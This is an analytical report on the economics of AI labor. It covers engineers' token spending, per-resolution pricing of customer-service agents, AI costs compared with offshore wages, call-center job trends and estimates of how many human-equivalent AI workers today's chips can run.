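A large AI bill can also be a sign of weak agents. Landymore (2026) reports in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. In the simulations in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, the best agent budget was more than half of developer costs when agents were capable, bugs were cheap and the project moved fast, and was often less than half otherwise. But the teams that spent the most on agents relative to developers had the least capable agents, and these teams were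 cheaper than human-only teams in fewer than half of the scenarios.

By contrast, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, blame the overruns at Uber and Meta on bad incentives and argue that firms have plenty of worthwhile uses for tokens. They spoke with more than 50 companies. Some employees at an aerospace manufacturer used up a $250 monthly limit in four days. An airline now pays for tokens out of each project's expected revenue, as it does for travel and contractors, which gives its teams a reason to stop when the tokens bring in less than they cost. The research firm behind the article sells forecasts of this market, so it has some interest in the optimistic view.

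Spending since the leaderboards fell out of favor doesn't settle the question. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the top 1% of firms on Ramp cut their AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month. But the average price of a token had fallen 41% since March, so these firms may well have been using more tokens than in the spring. Naga said in August that four times as many Uber employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. As Rogelberg notes, he didn't say whether Uber's total computing use had gone up or down.

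A better test is how much more work gets done for each additional dollar spent on AI. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring developers' work, found that the 20% of developers who spent the least on tokens used about $3 worth each in the first quarter of 2026 and completed 11 code changes each. The top 20% spent $1,822 each and completed 23. The 12 additional changes cost about $152 each, which is less than two hours of a median developer's loaded wage. That looks like a bargain if the tokens produced the additional changes, but the heavy users may have been more productive to begin with.

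Agarwal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing the same JetBrains engineers across weeks. When engineers doubled their token use, they made only about 10% more commits. If the value of their work rose in proportion to commits, and the extra tokens caused the increase, doubling a median developer's token use would be worth about $1,600 a month. This would pay for itself if the developer's current monthly token bill was below $1,600, well above what Uber's typical engineer was spending. For a developer whose token bill already matched their loaded wage, doubling it would cost about ten times what it returned, unless most of the benefit came from work not recorded in commits.

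## What do sellers charge for a finished piece of AI work?

Most of the AI prices given so far are for an attempt, so the buyer pays even if the work is useless. Under outcome-based pricing, the seller charges only when the AI finishes the job. The clearest examples are in customer service, where sellers charge about $1 to $2 for each query that an AI agent resolves.

### Seats, actions, conversations and outcomes

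Besides charging by the token, sellers can charge by the seat or by the conversation. With a per-seat price, the buyer pays for each employee with access, however much that employee uses the AI. A per-conversation price is the same for every customer who contacts the agent, including those who end up talking to a person.

The same work can have very different prices under different pricing systems. In Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, an agent that looks up a customer's order performs two actions at $0.10 each, so the query costs $0.20. A buyer on Salesforce's per-conversation plan would pay $2 for the same query.

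Companies that sell coding agents mostly charge for effort. In April 2025, the startup Cognition sold its agent Devin in units of about 15 minutes of active work, at $2.25 each on its cheapest plan. That is about $9 per hour of running time, not per hour-equivalent. The buyer also pays for failures, so if a job takes four units and Devin succeeds half the time, each success costs $18 on average.

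### List prices since 2023

Intercom launched its customer-service agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Abbas (2026) reports in *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?* that the price was still $0.99 in October 2026. By then Intercom had renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce had bought it (Salesforce, 2026).

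| Seller | Earlier price | Latest price |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 per resolution (2023) | $0.99 per resolution or planned handoff, $9.99 per qualified sales lead |
| Salesforce Agentforce | $2 per conversation | $2 per conversation, $0.10 per action (added May 2025) or $2 per resolution (added July 2026) |
| Zendesk | $1.00 to $1.50 per resolution bought in advance, $2 otherwise (July 2024) | $1.50 per resolution on Amazon's software marketplace (October 2026) |
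| Sierra | No list price | Negotiated with each customer |

Zendesk's $1.50 price is only a rough guide. AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* tells buyers to arrange a private offer instead of using the public listing, and Zendesk is negotiating prices with new customers while it changes its billing system. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes charging for results, such as a resolved query or a customer talked out of canceling, and charging per conversation when an agent mainly greets and redirects customers.

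### What counts as a resolution

Customers often leave without saying whether the answer helped, so the seller needs a rule for whether to charge in those cases. The rules below come from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Martin's interview with a Salesforce executive in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, and Zendesk. The Salesforce column covers the Help Agent, the product Salesforce sells per resolution.

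| What the customer does | Fin | Salesforce | Zendesk, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes silent after an answer | Charge after 24 hours | Charge after 2 hours, or 10 minutes by phone | Charge after 72 hours if an AI model judges the request resolved |
| Asks for a person | Usually no charge | No charge, unless the final feedback is positive | No charge |
| Comes back later | Fin removes the charge if it's the same conversation | Only the original session counts | No charge if it's within 72 hours |

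Salesforce also requires at least two turns of messages, which excludes people who leave immediately. But it can still count a resolution when a customer closes the window in frustration and goes to a competitor. The Salesforce executive told Martin that the company has "no visibility" into why customers leave. Fin also charges for frustrated customers who leave quietly, but not if it detects their frustration and transfers them to a person.

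Businesses sometimes pay for Fin's work even when a person still has to finish it. If a business sets up a procedure in which Fin collects information and then transfers the customer, each completed transfer costs $0.99. The business can also be charged when a customer asks for a person, Fin asks for more details first, and the customer then gives up.

In all three systems, the seller's software determines whether the buyer owes money. Salesforce offers transcripts and session counts if a buyer disputes the bill. Zendesk uses its own AI model to check the work, though Zendesk (2026) describes the check as independent. AI judges were far too lenient with newer models in the Remote Labor Index, so a buyer should read a sample of the conversations that pass the check.

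### How the definition changes the price

The price of a real resolution depends on how many of the charges are for problems the agent actually solved:

effective price = list price / share of charged cases actually solved

If one in five customers billed as resolved had in fact given up, a $0.99 resolution would cost the buyer $1.24 per problem solved, and a $2 resolution would cost $2.50. If only 66% of the resolutions Fin billed were real, it would cost as much per problem solved as a seller that charged $1.50 and billed only for solved problems. Some of the customers who gave up may also phone later, and the buyer would then pay for a person as well.

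Minimum charges can raise the price per resolution for small businesses. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, it costs at least $49 a month, which covers 50 outcomes. A business with only five resolutions in a month pays $9.80 for each.

### Comparison with a human agent

A person's cost per resolved query (a ticket) is:

human cost per ticket = loaded hourly wage / tickets resolved per hour

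Suppose a support worker's loaded wage is $30 an hour, of which about $21 is pay.

| Tickets resolved per hour | Human cost per ticket | AI at $0.99 is cheaper by | AI at $2 is cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15.00 | 15 times | 7.5 times |
| 5 | $6.00 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 10 | $3.00 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 20 | $1.50 | 1.5 times | AI costs more |

Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts the cost of a human agent at roughly $10 to $15 per ticket, which is consistent with an agent handling two or three tickets an hour. That estimate is weak evidence because Sacra also gives Fin's launch price as $1.90, while Stripe and Intercom's chief executive both give $0.99. Many support centers also employ people in countries where wages are much lower, which shrinks the gap between human and AI costs.

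The AI usually resolves only some of the tickets, and these tend to be the easy ones. Salesforce says Agentforce has resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tickets that take a person 12 minutes each on average and cost $6,000 in total to handle. An AI resolves 700 and passes on the other 300.

If every ticket takes 12 minutes, the remaining 300 cost $1,800. If easy tickets take 6 minutes and hard ones take 26, the average is still 12 minutes, but the remaining 300, which are the hard ones, cost $3,900.

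| AI price | AI bill | Saving if all tickets are equally hard | Saving if the AI takes the easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution | $693 | 58% | 23% |
| $2 per resolution | $1,400 | 47% | 12% |
| $2 per conversation | $2,000 | 37% | 2% |

The savings are much smaller in the last column because the AI replaces six-minute tickets that cost the firm $3 each, half the average. A buyer who compares the $2 price with the $6 average would expect to save $4 per resolution but would save only $1.

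The firm gets even this saving only if it pays for fewer hours of human work. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two Intercom executives, the host says most support teams have more work than they can handle. Fin was helping them serve more customers and starting to affect hiring plans, but generally wasn't leading to layoffs.

### What the price says about costs

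Fin's price has had little to do with the cost of running it. When Fin launched, Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution but spent about $1.20 on each, losing 21 cents on every sale, according to an interview with its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, summarized by TBPN Digest (2025). The price was still $0.99 in 2025, when McCabe described the margins as very healthy.

Much of that change could have come from fewer failures. Fin resolved about 27% of conversations at launch and more than 67% later, according to GTMfund. If the $1.20 included the cost of failed conversations, each conversation cost about 32 cents. At the later success rate, that would be about 48 cents per resolution, even without cheaper models. The price also has to cover the engineering behind the higher success rate. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, attributes most of the improvement to work on how Fin finds and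 uses information, and only a few percentage points to better models.

Fin's sales prices are even better evidence that price depends more on the value to the buyer than on the cost of computing. Fin charges $9.99 when it questions a potential customer and decides they meet the buyer's criteria, but $0.99 when they don't. The two conversations could be almost identical and cost about the same to run. Salesforce likewise compares its pricing to paying a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbor's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn. In TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*, a Zendesk executive says buyers should think of agents as "a unit of labor."

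The cost of a human worker limits what sellers can charge, but competition seems to keep prices well below that limit. If it really costs $10 to $15 for a person to resolve a case, a seller could charge $5 and still save its customers money.

Part of the price also compensates the seller for the risk of failure. If Fin's success rate fell from 67% to 50%, its cost per resolution in the example above would rise from $0.48 to $0.65, while the buyer would still pay $0.99. The buyer keeps the risk of errors that nobody notices at first. If an agent gives a customer the wrong refund deadline and the customer says thanks, the seller gets paid and the buyer handles the complaint later.

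### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known test of whether AI can replace support staff. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. The host of The Cognitive Revolution recalls that the company was "a little cagey" about whether anyone had lost a job.

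The human work seems to have been cheap already, since $40 million a year for 2.3 million conversations a month is only about $1.45 per conversation. Each of the 700 agents would have handled about 20 conversations an hour, assuming 160 working hours a month. Klarna said its customers had previously needed 11 minutes to resolve an issue, so each agent would have had to handle nearly four chats at once. That is possible, but some of the conversations may never have needed a person.

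The $40 million was presumably net of the assistant's cost, so human agents would have cost somewhat more than $1.45 per conversation. Even so, an AI agent priced at $2 per conversation would probably have saved Klarna little or nothing. Building its own assistant made sense because Klarna could spread the engineering cost over tens of millions of conversations a year.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote support workers so that customers could always reach a person. It kept using its AI assistant for most chats, though many people took the change as proof that the AI had failed. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

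Klarna also had better evidence of success than customers not writing back. It reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which is hard to explain if customers were mostly giving up. But customers with unusual problems can get bad answers without changing that figure much, and Klarna most needed people for those cases.

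## Is AI cheaper than workers in low-wage countries?

Companies can buy human support as cheaply as Klarna seems to have done if they buy it from a low-wage country. AI developers charge about the same API prices everywhere, but full-time workers in the Philippines earn an average of about $2 an hour, compared with a US median of $24.51. The cost of AI relative to human labor therefore depends heavily on where the worker lives.

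### The break-even wage

A software agent's successful runs cost about $3.60 for each hour the work would take a human, or 3% of the $120 an hour that Ord uses for an engineer. The tokens cost the same whoever would have done the work, so AI is cheaper only when the worker costs more than $3.60 an hour. That is far less than a US engineer's pay, but many people in poorer countries earn even less.

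Failed runs and review raise the break-even wage. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm can pay a worker w for an hour-long task. Alternatively, it can pay m for AI, including retries, plus v hours of a worker's time for review and correction. AI is cheaper when:

m + v × w < w, or w > m / (1 − v)

The table assumes that half of all runs fail, that failed runs cost as much as successful ones, and that each check costs 24% as much as doing the work, as in GDPval.

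| What the AI's cost includes | m | v | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | $3.60 | 0 | $3.60 |
| Failed runs too | $7.20 | 0 | $7.20 |
| Failed runs and a check of every run | $7.20 | 0.48 | $13.85 |

If the buyer would also check a person's work once, the last figure falls to $9.47.

These numbers come from software tasks, and other jobs need very different amounts of computing per hour of human work. GPT-3.5's text labels cost less than $0.003 each in 2023. If a person can label 100 short texts an hour, the break-even wage is under 30 cents an hour, not counting the cost of checking the labels. In customer service, AI with a list price of $0.99 per resolved case costs $3.30 for the work a person does in an hour, if the person needs 18 minutes per case.

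### What workers earn and what clients pay

A foreign client pays far more for an hour of offshore work than the worker receives. Full-time workers in the Philippines earned an average of 21,544 pesos a month in 2024, and those in information and communications averaged 43,676, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025). Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, cites an outsourcing company's blog for a range of $243 to $1,948 a month for Filipino call-center workers, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the US.

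The figures for what clients pay also come from the industry. PITON-Global, which advises companies on outsourcing, puts the price of English-speaking phone agents in the Philippines at $8 to $18 an hour. About half of that is salary, and the rest covers benefits, offices, technology and management. Helpware, an outsourcing company, gives a range of $6 to $16 an hour for the Philippines or India.

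| Worker | Worker's pay per hour | Client's price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, average full-time worker | $2.00 | |
| Philippines, information and communications | $4.10 | |
| Philippines, call center | $1.40–$11.20 | $8–$18 |
| Philippines or India, call center | | $6–$16 |
| US, call center | $16.50 | $25–$50 |

(Hourly pay assumes 173 working hours a month and about 61.6 pesos to the dollar.)

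Industry totals give a rough check on the sellers' prices. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in revenue and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $21,000 in revenue per worker, or $10 per hour over a 2,080-hour year. The average includes software and back-office work as well as call centers.

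An American retailer deciding whether to replace a Manila call center with AI should compare the AI's cost with the $6 to $18 an hour it pays the outsourcer. A shop in Manila should compare it with the cost of its own clerk, which may be only a little over $2 an hour. An AI that costs $3.60 for the equivalent of an hour's work would save the retailer money but cost the shop more than a clerk at that rate.

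### Gartner's forecast for 2030

The research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030, generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved customer-service case, which is more than many offshore agents who serve consumers. Whether $3 is a lot depends on how long a person would take:

| Time per case | Agent at $6 an hour | Agent at $10 an hour | Agent at $16 an hour | US agent at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
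| 6 minutes | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.60 | $3.50 |
| 18 minutes | $1.80 | $3.00 | $4.80 | $10.50 |
| 45 minutes | $4.50 | $7.50 | $12.00 | $26.25 |

At $3 per case, AI would cost the same as an average-priced Filipino worker on an 18-minute case and far more on a six-minute one. It would still be much cheaper than a US agent on all but the shortest cases.

Gartner expects data centers to become more expensive and AI sellers to stop subsidizing their customers. Both could happen, but AI of a given quality keeps getting cheaper to run, so sellers can raise their margins without raising prices, as happened with Fin.

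Gartner also expects companies to give AI more complex cases, which use more tokens and need expensive specialists to set up. This is its most convincing reason. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, similarly points to costs beyond the model, such as governance and the software that coordinates it. But complex cases also take people longer. If AI's average cost rises to $3 because it has moved from six-minute cases to 45-minute ones, it has become cheaper relative to an offshore agent handling the same cases.

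Gartner's announcement doesn't include a calculation or the cost of an offshore agent, so its forecast is hard to assess. 365Outsource's *Philippine Call Centers Shift to Outcome-Based Pricing* is much more favorable to AI. It puts an 18-minute case at $3.60 to $4.80 for a Filipino agent and $0.50 to $1.50 for an AI that a Filipino worker supervises. But these figures are hardly neutral, since they come from an industry report that quotes PITON-Global's chief executive arguing against hourly billing.

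Low wages can make supervised AI cheaper by reducing the cost of human review. With two checks per success, the software agent in the earlier table needs 0.48 hours of review per hour-equivalent. The total cost per hour-equivalent is about $52 with a reviewer paid $93 an hour, but $12 with an equally capable reviewer paid $10 an hour.

### The same tasks at US and Beijing wages

Professional work in some middle-income countries is expensive enough to leave AI plenty of room to undercut it. *AlphaEval* estimated that its 94 tasks, taken from seven companies, would take people 2,420 hours. That work would cost $154,000 to $231,000 at US wages and 391,000 to 570,000 yuan (about $56,000 to $81,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) at Beijing wages. These figures include benefits, which add 30% to US wages and 45% to Chinese wages.

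Dividing the midpoint of each range by the hours gives:

| Kind of work | US, per hour | Beijing, per hour | Beijing as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and investment | $77 | $37 | 48% |
| Healthcare and life sciences | $53 | $22 | 42% |
| Technology research | $75 | $28 | 37% |
| Human resources | $58 | $19 | 33% |
| Software engineering | $81 | $22 | 28% |
| Procurement and operations | $108 | $30 | 28% |
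| All tasks | $80 | $28 | 36% |

An agent at $3.60 per hour-equivalent would cost about 4% as much as the US software engineer and 16% as much as the one in Beijing. Even the $13.85 break-even wage, which includes the cost of failures and checks, is well below the Beijing engineer's cost.

The hours are uncertain. An AI model estimated them, and experts then multiplied its estimates by factors from 0.33 to 1.54. Most of that error cancels out in the comparison between the two countries, since the same hours apply to both. But the comparison assumes that workers in both places are equally fast, and it uses Beijing's wages, which are high for China.

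The researchers value the output of the best agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, at $110,000 to $165,000 at US wages. At Beijing wages, the same output would be worth about $49,000. Both values are probably too high, because a report that scores 70% is valued at 70% of an expert's pay even if a client would reject it.

### Why low wages delay automation at home

If wages in one country are a tenth of those in another, AI has to become ten times cheaper before it can replace the same work in the lower-wage country. If AI prices keep falling at the recent rate, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, that would take 12 to 17 months. Low wages alone therefore wouldn't protect workers for long from an AI that can already do their jobs.

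Setup costs could extend the delay. Suppose an AI system costs $20,000 to install and $1 to run for each hour of human work it replaces. If that work costs $16.50 an hour, the savings cover the installation after about 1,300 hours, less than one person's working year. If the work costs $2 an hour, recovering the installation cost takes 20,000 hours, or nearly ten working years.

Many tasks in poor countries could also be automated without AI. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) finds that fixed-rule software could handle more than half of the automatable tasks in low-income countries, compared with about a quarter in high-income ones. AI plays a material part in roughly 35% of such tasks in the poorest countries and over 70% in the richest. Using AI also depends on digital infrastructure, organization and skills, which token prices don't include.

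Language can also change the price. If the same text takes twice as many tokens in another language as in English, it costs twice as much to process. Models also tend to make more mistakes in languages with little training text, which adds to the cost of checking their output.

Price may matter less to firms in rich countries. Anthropic (2025) found that computing and mathematical tasks cost its business customers over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated their use of its API. Where AI costs 3% of a wage, a 50% increase brings it to only 4.5%, but where it costs 60%, the same increase brings it to 90% and removes most of the saving.

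Sellers could also charge less where wages are lower. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a foreign AI supplier that bargains with each buyer over the saving:

price = supplier's share of the saving × human cost + (1 − supplier's share) × supplier's cost

If an AI supplier spends $1 to do an hour's worth of human work and gets half the saving, it charges $15.50 where a worker costs $30 an hour and $1.50 where a worker costs $2. Both buyers then have a reason to switch. The supplier couldn't charge them different rates with a uniform price per token, but it could with negotiated contracts.

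A firm that saves money by using AI can still make its country poorer, because the payment for the AI goes abroad. In Levy Yeyati's model, based on Brazilian accounts, wages have already fallen to the lowest level that people will accept. Using more foreign AI in local services then reduces the country's real output if the supplier keeps more than about 15% of the saving. The threshold for exporters is about 66%, because lower production costs let them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the AI.

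### Why low wages don't protect exported work

A client in a rich country can buy AI whether or not anyone in the worker's country has adopted it, so poor connectivity or a shortage of technical staff there is no obstacle. Clients have also often already separated offshore tasks from the rest of the business and specified them in writing, which makes the tasks easier to hand to an AI.

Latif (2026) argues in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* that AI could remove the price advantage that freelancers in developing countries have relied on. In a survey of 52 online freelancers in Nairobi and 20 follow-up interviews, workers described growing competition. They also used AI themselves, which saved them time, some of it on unpaid tasks. A sample of 52 people in one city can't show how common these experiences are.

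Replacing offshore staff saves less, though. If AI costs $2 per case and each case takes 18 minutes, replacing a US agent at $35 an hour saves $8.50 per case, while replacing an offshore agent at $10 an hour saves only $1. A company with both should usually replace the US agents first. A small drop in quality could cancel the $1 saving, although offshore agents have quality problems too. If offshore agents fail to resolve one case in five, each resolved case costs $3.75 instead of $3.

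AI can also lower the offshore agent's cost per case. A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. With that gain, the $3 case would cost about $2.61.

### Call-center jobs since 2023

Worldwide call-center employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-over-year declines in the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries, which is consistent with AI saving employers more where wages are higher.

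The Philippine call-center and business-process industry is still growing. Its trade association says it added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in August that AI makes support cheaper, so companies buy more of it. He also points to falling unemployment in India and the Philippines since 2021, but this is weak evidence because the pandemic had pushed unemployment up.

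Work moving from expensive countries to cheaper ones could explain both trends, but offshore workers seem to have been affected too. In middle-income countries, Revelio Labs found that call-center jobs kept pace with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. The timing suggests that AI was the cause but doesn't prove it. Among those who left call centers for other jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose 7% to 13%.

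The Philippine total doesn't show how many workers the industry would have hired without AI. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the original target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. The new target would require roughly 4%, close to the 3.7% the industry reported for 2025. US proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce hiring, so a slowdown over the next few years wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had become cheaper than Filipino workers.

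## How many human-equivalent AI workers can today's chips run?

The supply of chips limits how much work AI can do, even when it costs less than any worker would accept. To estimate that limit, researchers convert the computing capacity of existing chips into a number of human-equivalent AI workers, which some models of economic growth use as an input. One such worker is the amount of AI output that matches a person's working day, on tasks the AI can do. They usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

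The central estimate is that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million human-equivalent AI workers in late 2025, but this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty is about how much computing it takes to do a day of human work, not how many chips OpenAI has.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made the estimate for Epoch AI with a simple division:

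AI workers = tokens produced per day / tokens that match one person's working day

They estimated daily tokens in two ways, one of which started from OpenAI's chips. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips serving customers reach 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which leaves about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, two for each of the 50 to 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) it uses at a time. Dividing daily operations by operations per token gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

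The other estimate started from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for API customers, that is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI also compared this with the 980 trillion tokens that Google processed in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. The comparison is a weak check because Google's total probably includes input to its models as well as their output.

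Denain and colleagues first used human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute, to convert a person's working day into tokens. Eight hours comes to 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 79 million workers. But this assumes that GPT-5 gets as much done with a token as a person does.

They also used METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's worth of human work. An eight-hour day then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the result falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining both conversions gave the median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (The article's subtitle has "tens of millions" instead.)

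Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a small fraction of the world's workforce. They would also be several hundred times the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, so they would matter much more if OpenAI put most of them on AI research.

The estimate of 7 million AI workers doesn't include the labor needed to check their work. At GDPval's review times, checking all of it would take about 1.9 million full-time experts.

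### Counting brains instead of tokens

An older method divides available computing power by the amount a human brain would need. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would run the equivalent of about 116,000 brains.

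Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference between those figures is a factor of 70. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, so it may come from an earlier draft, like the subtitle.

Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the brain method runs each brain 24 hours a day while the token method counts eight-hour working days. Eight hours of brain time takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, so OpenAI's chips could supply about 350,000 working days every day, one-twentieth of the token method's 7 million.

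The remaining gap comes from GPT-5 using less computation per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would use about 10¹⁴ operations per token. GPT-5 uses 200 to 1,200 times fewer, but it also needs more tokens than a person would for the same task, which offsets part of that advantage.

Carlsmith considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible, which makes the brain-based count even less certain than Epoch's:

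| Operations per second to match a brain | AI workers OpenAI could run, in eight-hour days |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 35 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 350,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3,500 |

Carlsmith also warns against using his numbers alone to estimate what real computers can do, because a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer to use its arithmetic capacity. For tasks that AI already does, measured token use is a much better guide. The brain-based method could be useful for abilities that no model has yet, but it would depend on software that nobody has written.

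### The same calculation with 2026 inputs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's chip total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split about evenly between inference and research. The roughly 870,000 used for inference are 1.8 times the number Denain and colleagues assumed. If each chip still produces as many tokens as before, OpenAI could produce about 34.5 trillion tokens a day.

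This total is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its computers would use about 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that into a number of chips, based on the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

Newer evidence on tokens per working day comes from Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026). Their *AI Value Capture* describes how analysts at their research firm, SemiAnalysis, have agents build financial models and turn spreadsheets into dashboards. Eight hours' worth of this work costs very roughly $7 to $30 with Claude Opus 4.7. At the firm's average price of $0.99 per million tokens, that is about 7 to 30 million tokens.

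Dividing 34.5 trillion by these figures gives 1.2 to 4.9 million workers, fewer than Epoch's median despite the extra chips. But the division mixes two kinds of tokens. The 34.5 trillion are tokens that a model writes, while the SemiAnalysis agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write. Over 90% of what they read is cached text, which takes little computation to process.

Token prices can roughly correct for this. Opus 4.7's output tokens cost $25 per million, about 25 times as much as the agents' average token. At that ratio, a working day takes the equivalent of 0.28 to 1.2 million output tokens.

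| Measure of a working day | Tokens per day of work | Workers at 19 trillion tokens a day | Workers at 34.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 0.24 million | 79 million | 144 million |
| METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million | 4.3–43 million |
| Analyst work, all tokens counted equally | 7–30 million | 0.6–2.7 million | 1.2–4.9 million |
| Analyst work, weighted by price | 0.28–1.2 million | 16–68 million | 29–123 million |

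The figure in the last row is probably too high. Cached text takes little computation to process but still takes up memory, and prices also reflect what customers will pay. The figure in the row above it is almost certainly too low.

The next table shows how far each input could move the answer if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Range | Largest change in the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
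| OpenAI's H100-equivalents | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.75 times |
| Share of the chips' theoretical speed | 5–30% | 6 times |
| Parameters GPT-5 uses per token | 50–300 billion | 6 times |
| Agents' tokens counted equally or by price | $0.99 or $25 per million | 25 times |
| Output tokens per working day | 0.24–8 million | 33 times |

The count of ChatGPT messages somewhat narrows the range of the second and third inputs, but no similar data narrows the range of the last one. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a 33-fold difference equals about two and a half years of growth, so a good measurement of the computing that agents use per hour of accepted work would improve the estimate far more than better data on chips would.

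Even then, the number would vary widely between tasks. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through. The same chips could therefore do the work of many more translators than programmers.

### Chips per worker

A more direct approach is to estimate how long an H100 takes to do an hour of expert work. caseymilkweed's blog post *Compute as People* puts this at half an hour, because in METR's data about $80 of model use seemed to match 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 per hour of work, half the price of renting an H100 for an hour on Amazon's cloud. At that rate, the world's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million experts at a time, less than 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

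The weak point in this estimate is the implied rental price of about $12 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, $6 buys three hours on the chip instead of half an hour, and the estimate falls from 8 million to 1.3 million. However, API prices include a profit margin, so the model may have used less than $6 of chip time.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they all ran only inference around the clock, they could match 96 million people working eight-hour days if an hour of expert work takes half an H100-hour, or 16 million if it takes three. That is 2% to 10% of knowledge workers.

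*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, another blog post, estimates that 6.8 million agents could run at once in early 2026. It assumes 3.6 million chips for inference and 15 agents on each eight-chip server, with half the capacity held back for busy periods. Each agent writes 100 tokens a second, or nearly 3 million in eight hours, which is within the range from METR's tasks.

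*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In its *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading AI company to have about 7 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and to use 6% of them, or about 400,000, to run AI researchers. Those chips would run 300,000 copies of a model, each at 230 tokens a second, about 20 times human thinking speed. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as 6 million people.

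All of these estimates can be put in the same unit:

| Estimate | H100-hours per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | 0.02 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 0.07 |
| Epoch AI, median | 0.2 |
| caseymilkweed | 0.5 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 0.5 |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 4 |

The two low figures at the top come from treating thinking speed as work done. The estimates based on agents at work are closer together, but their agreement is weak evidence because Epoch and caseymilkweed both rely on METR's software tasks.

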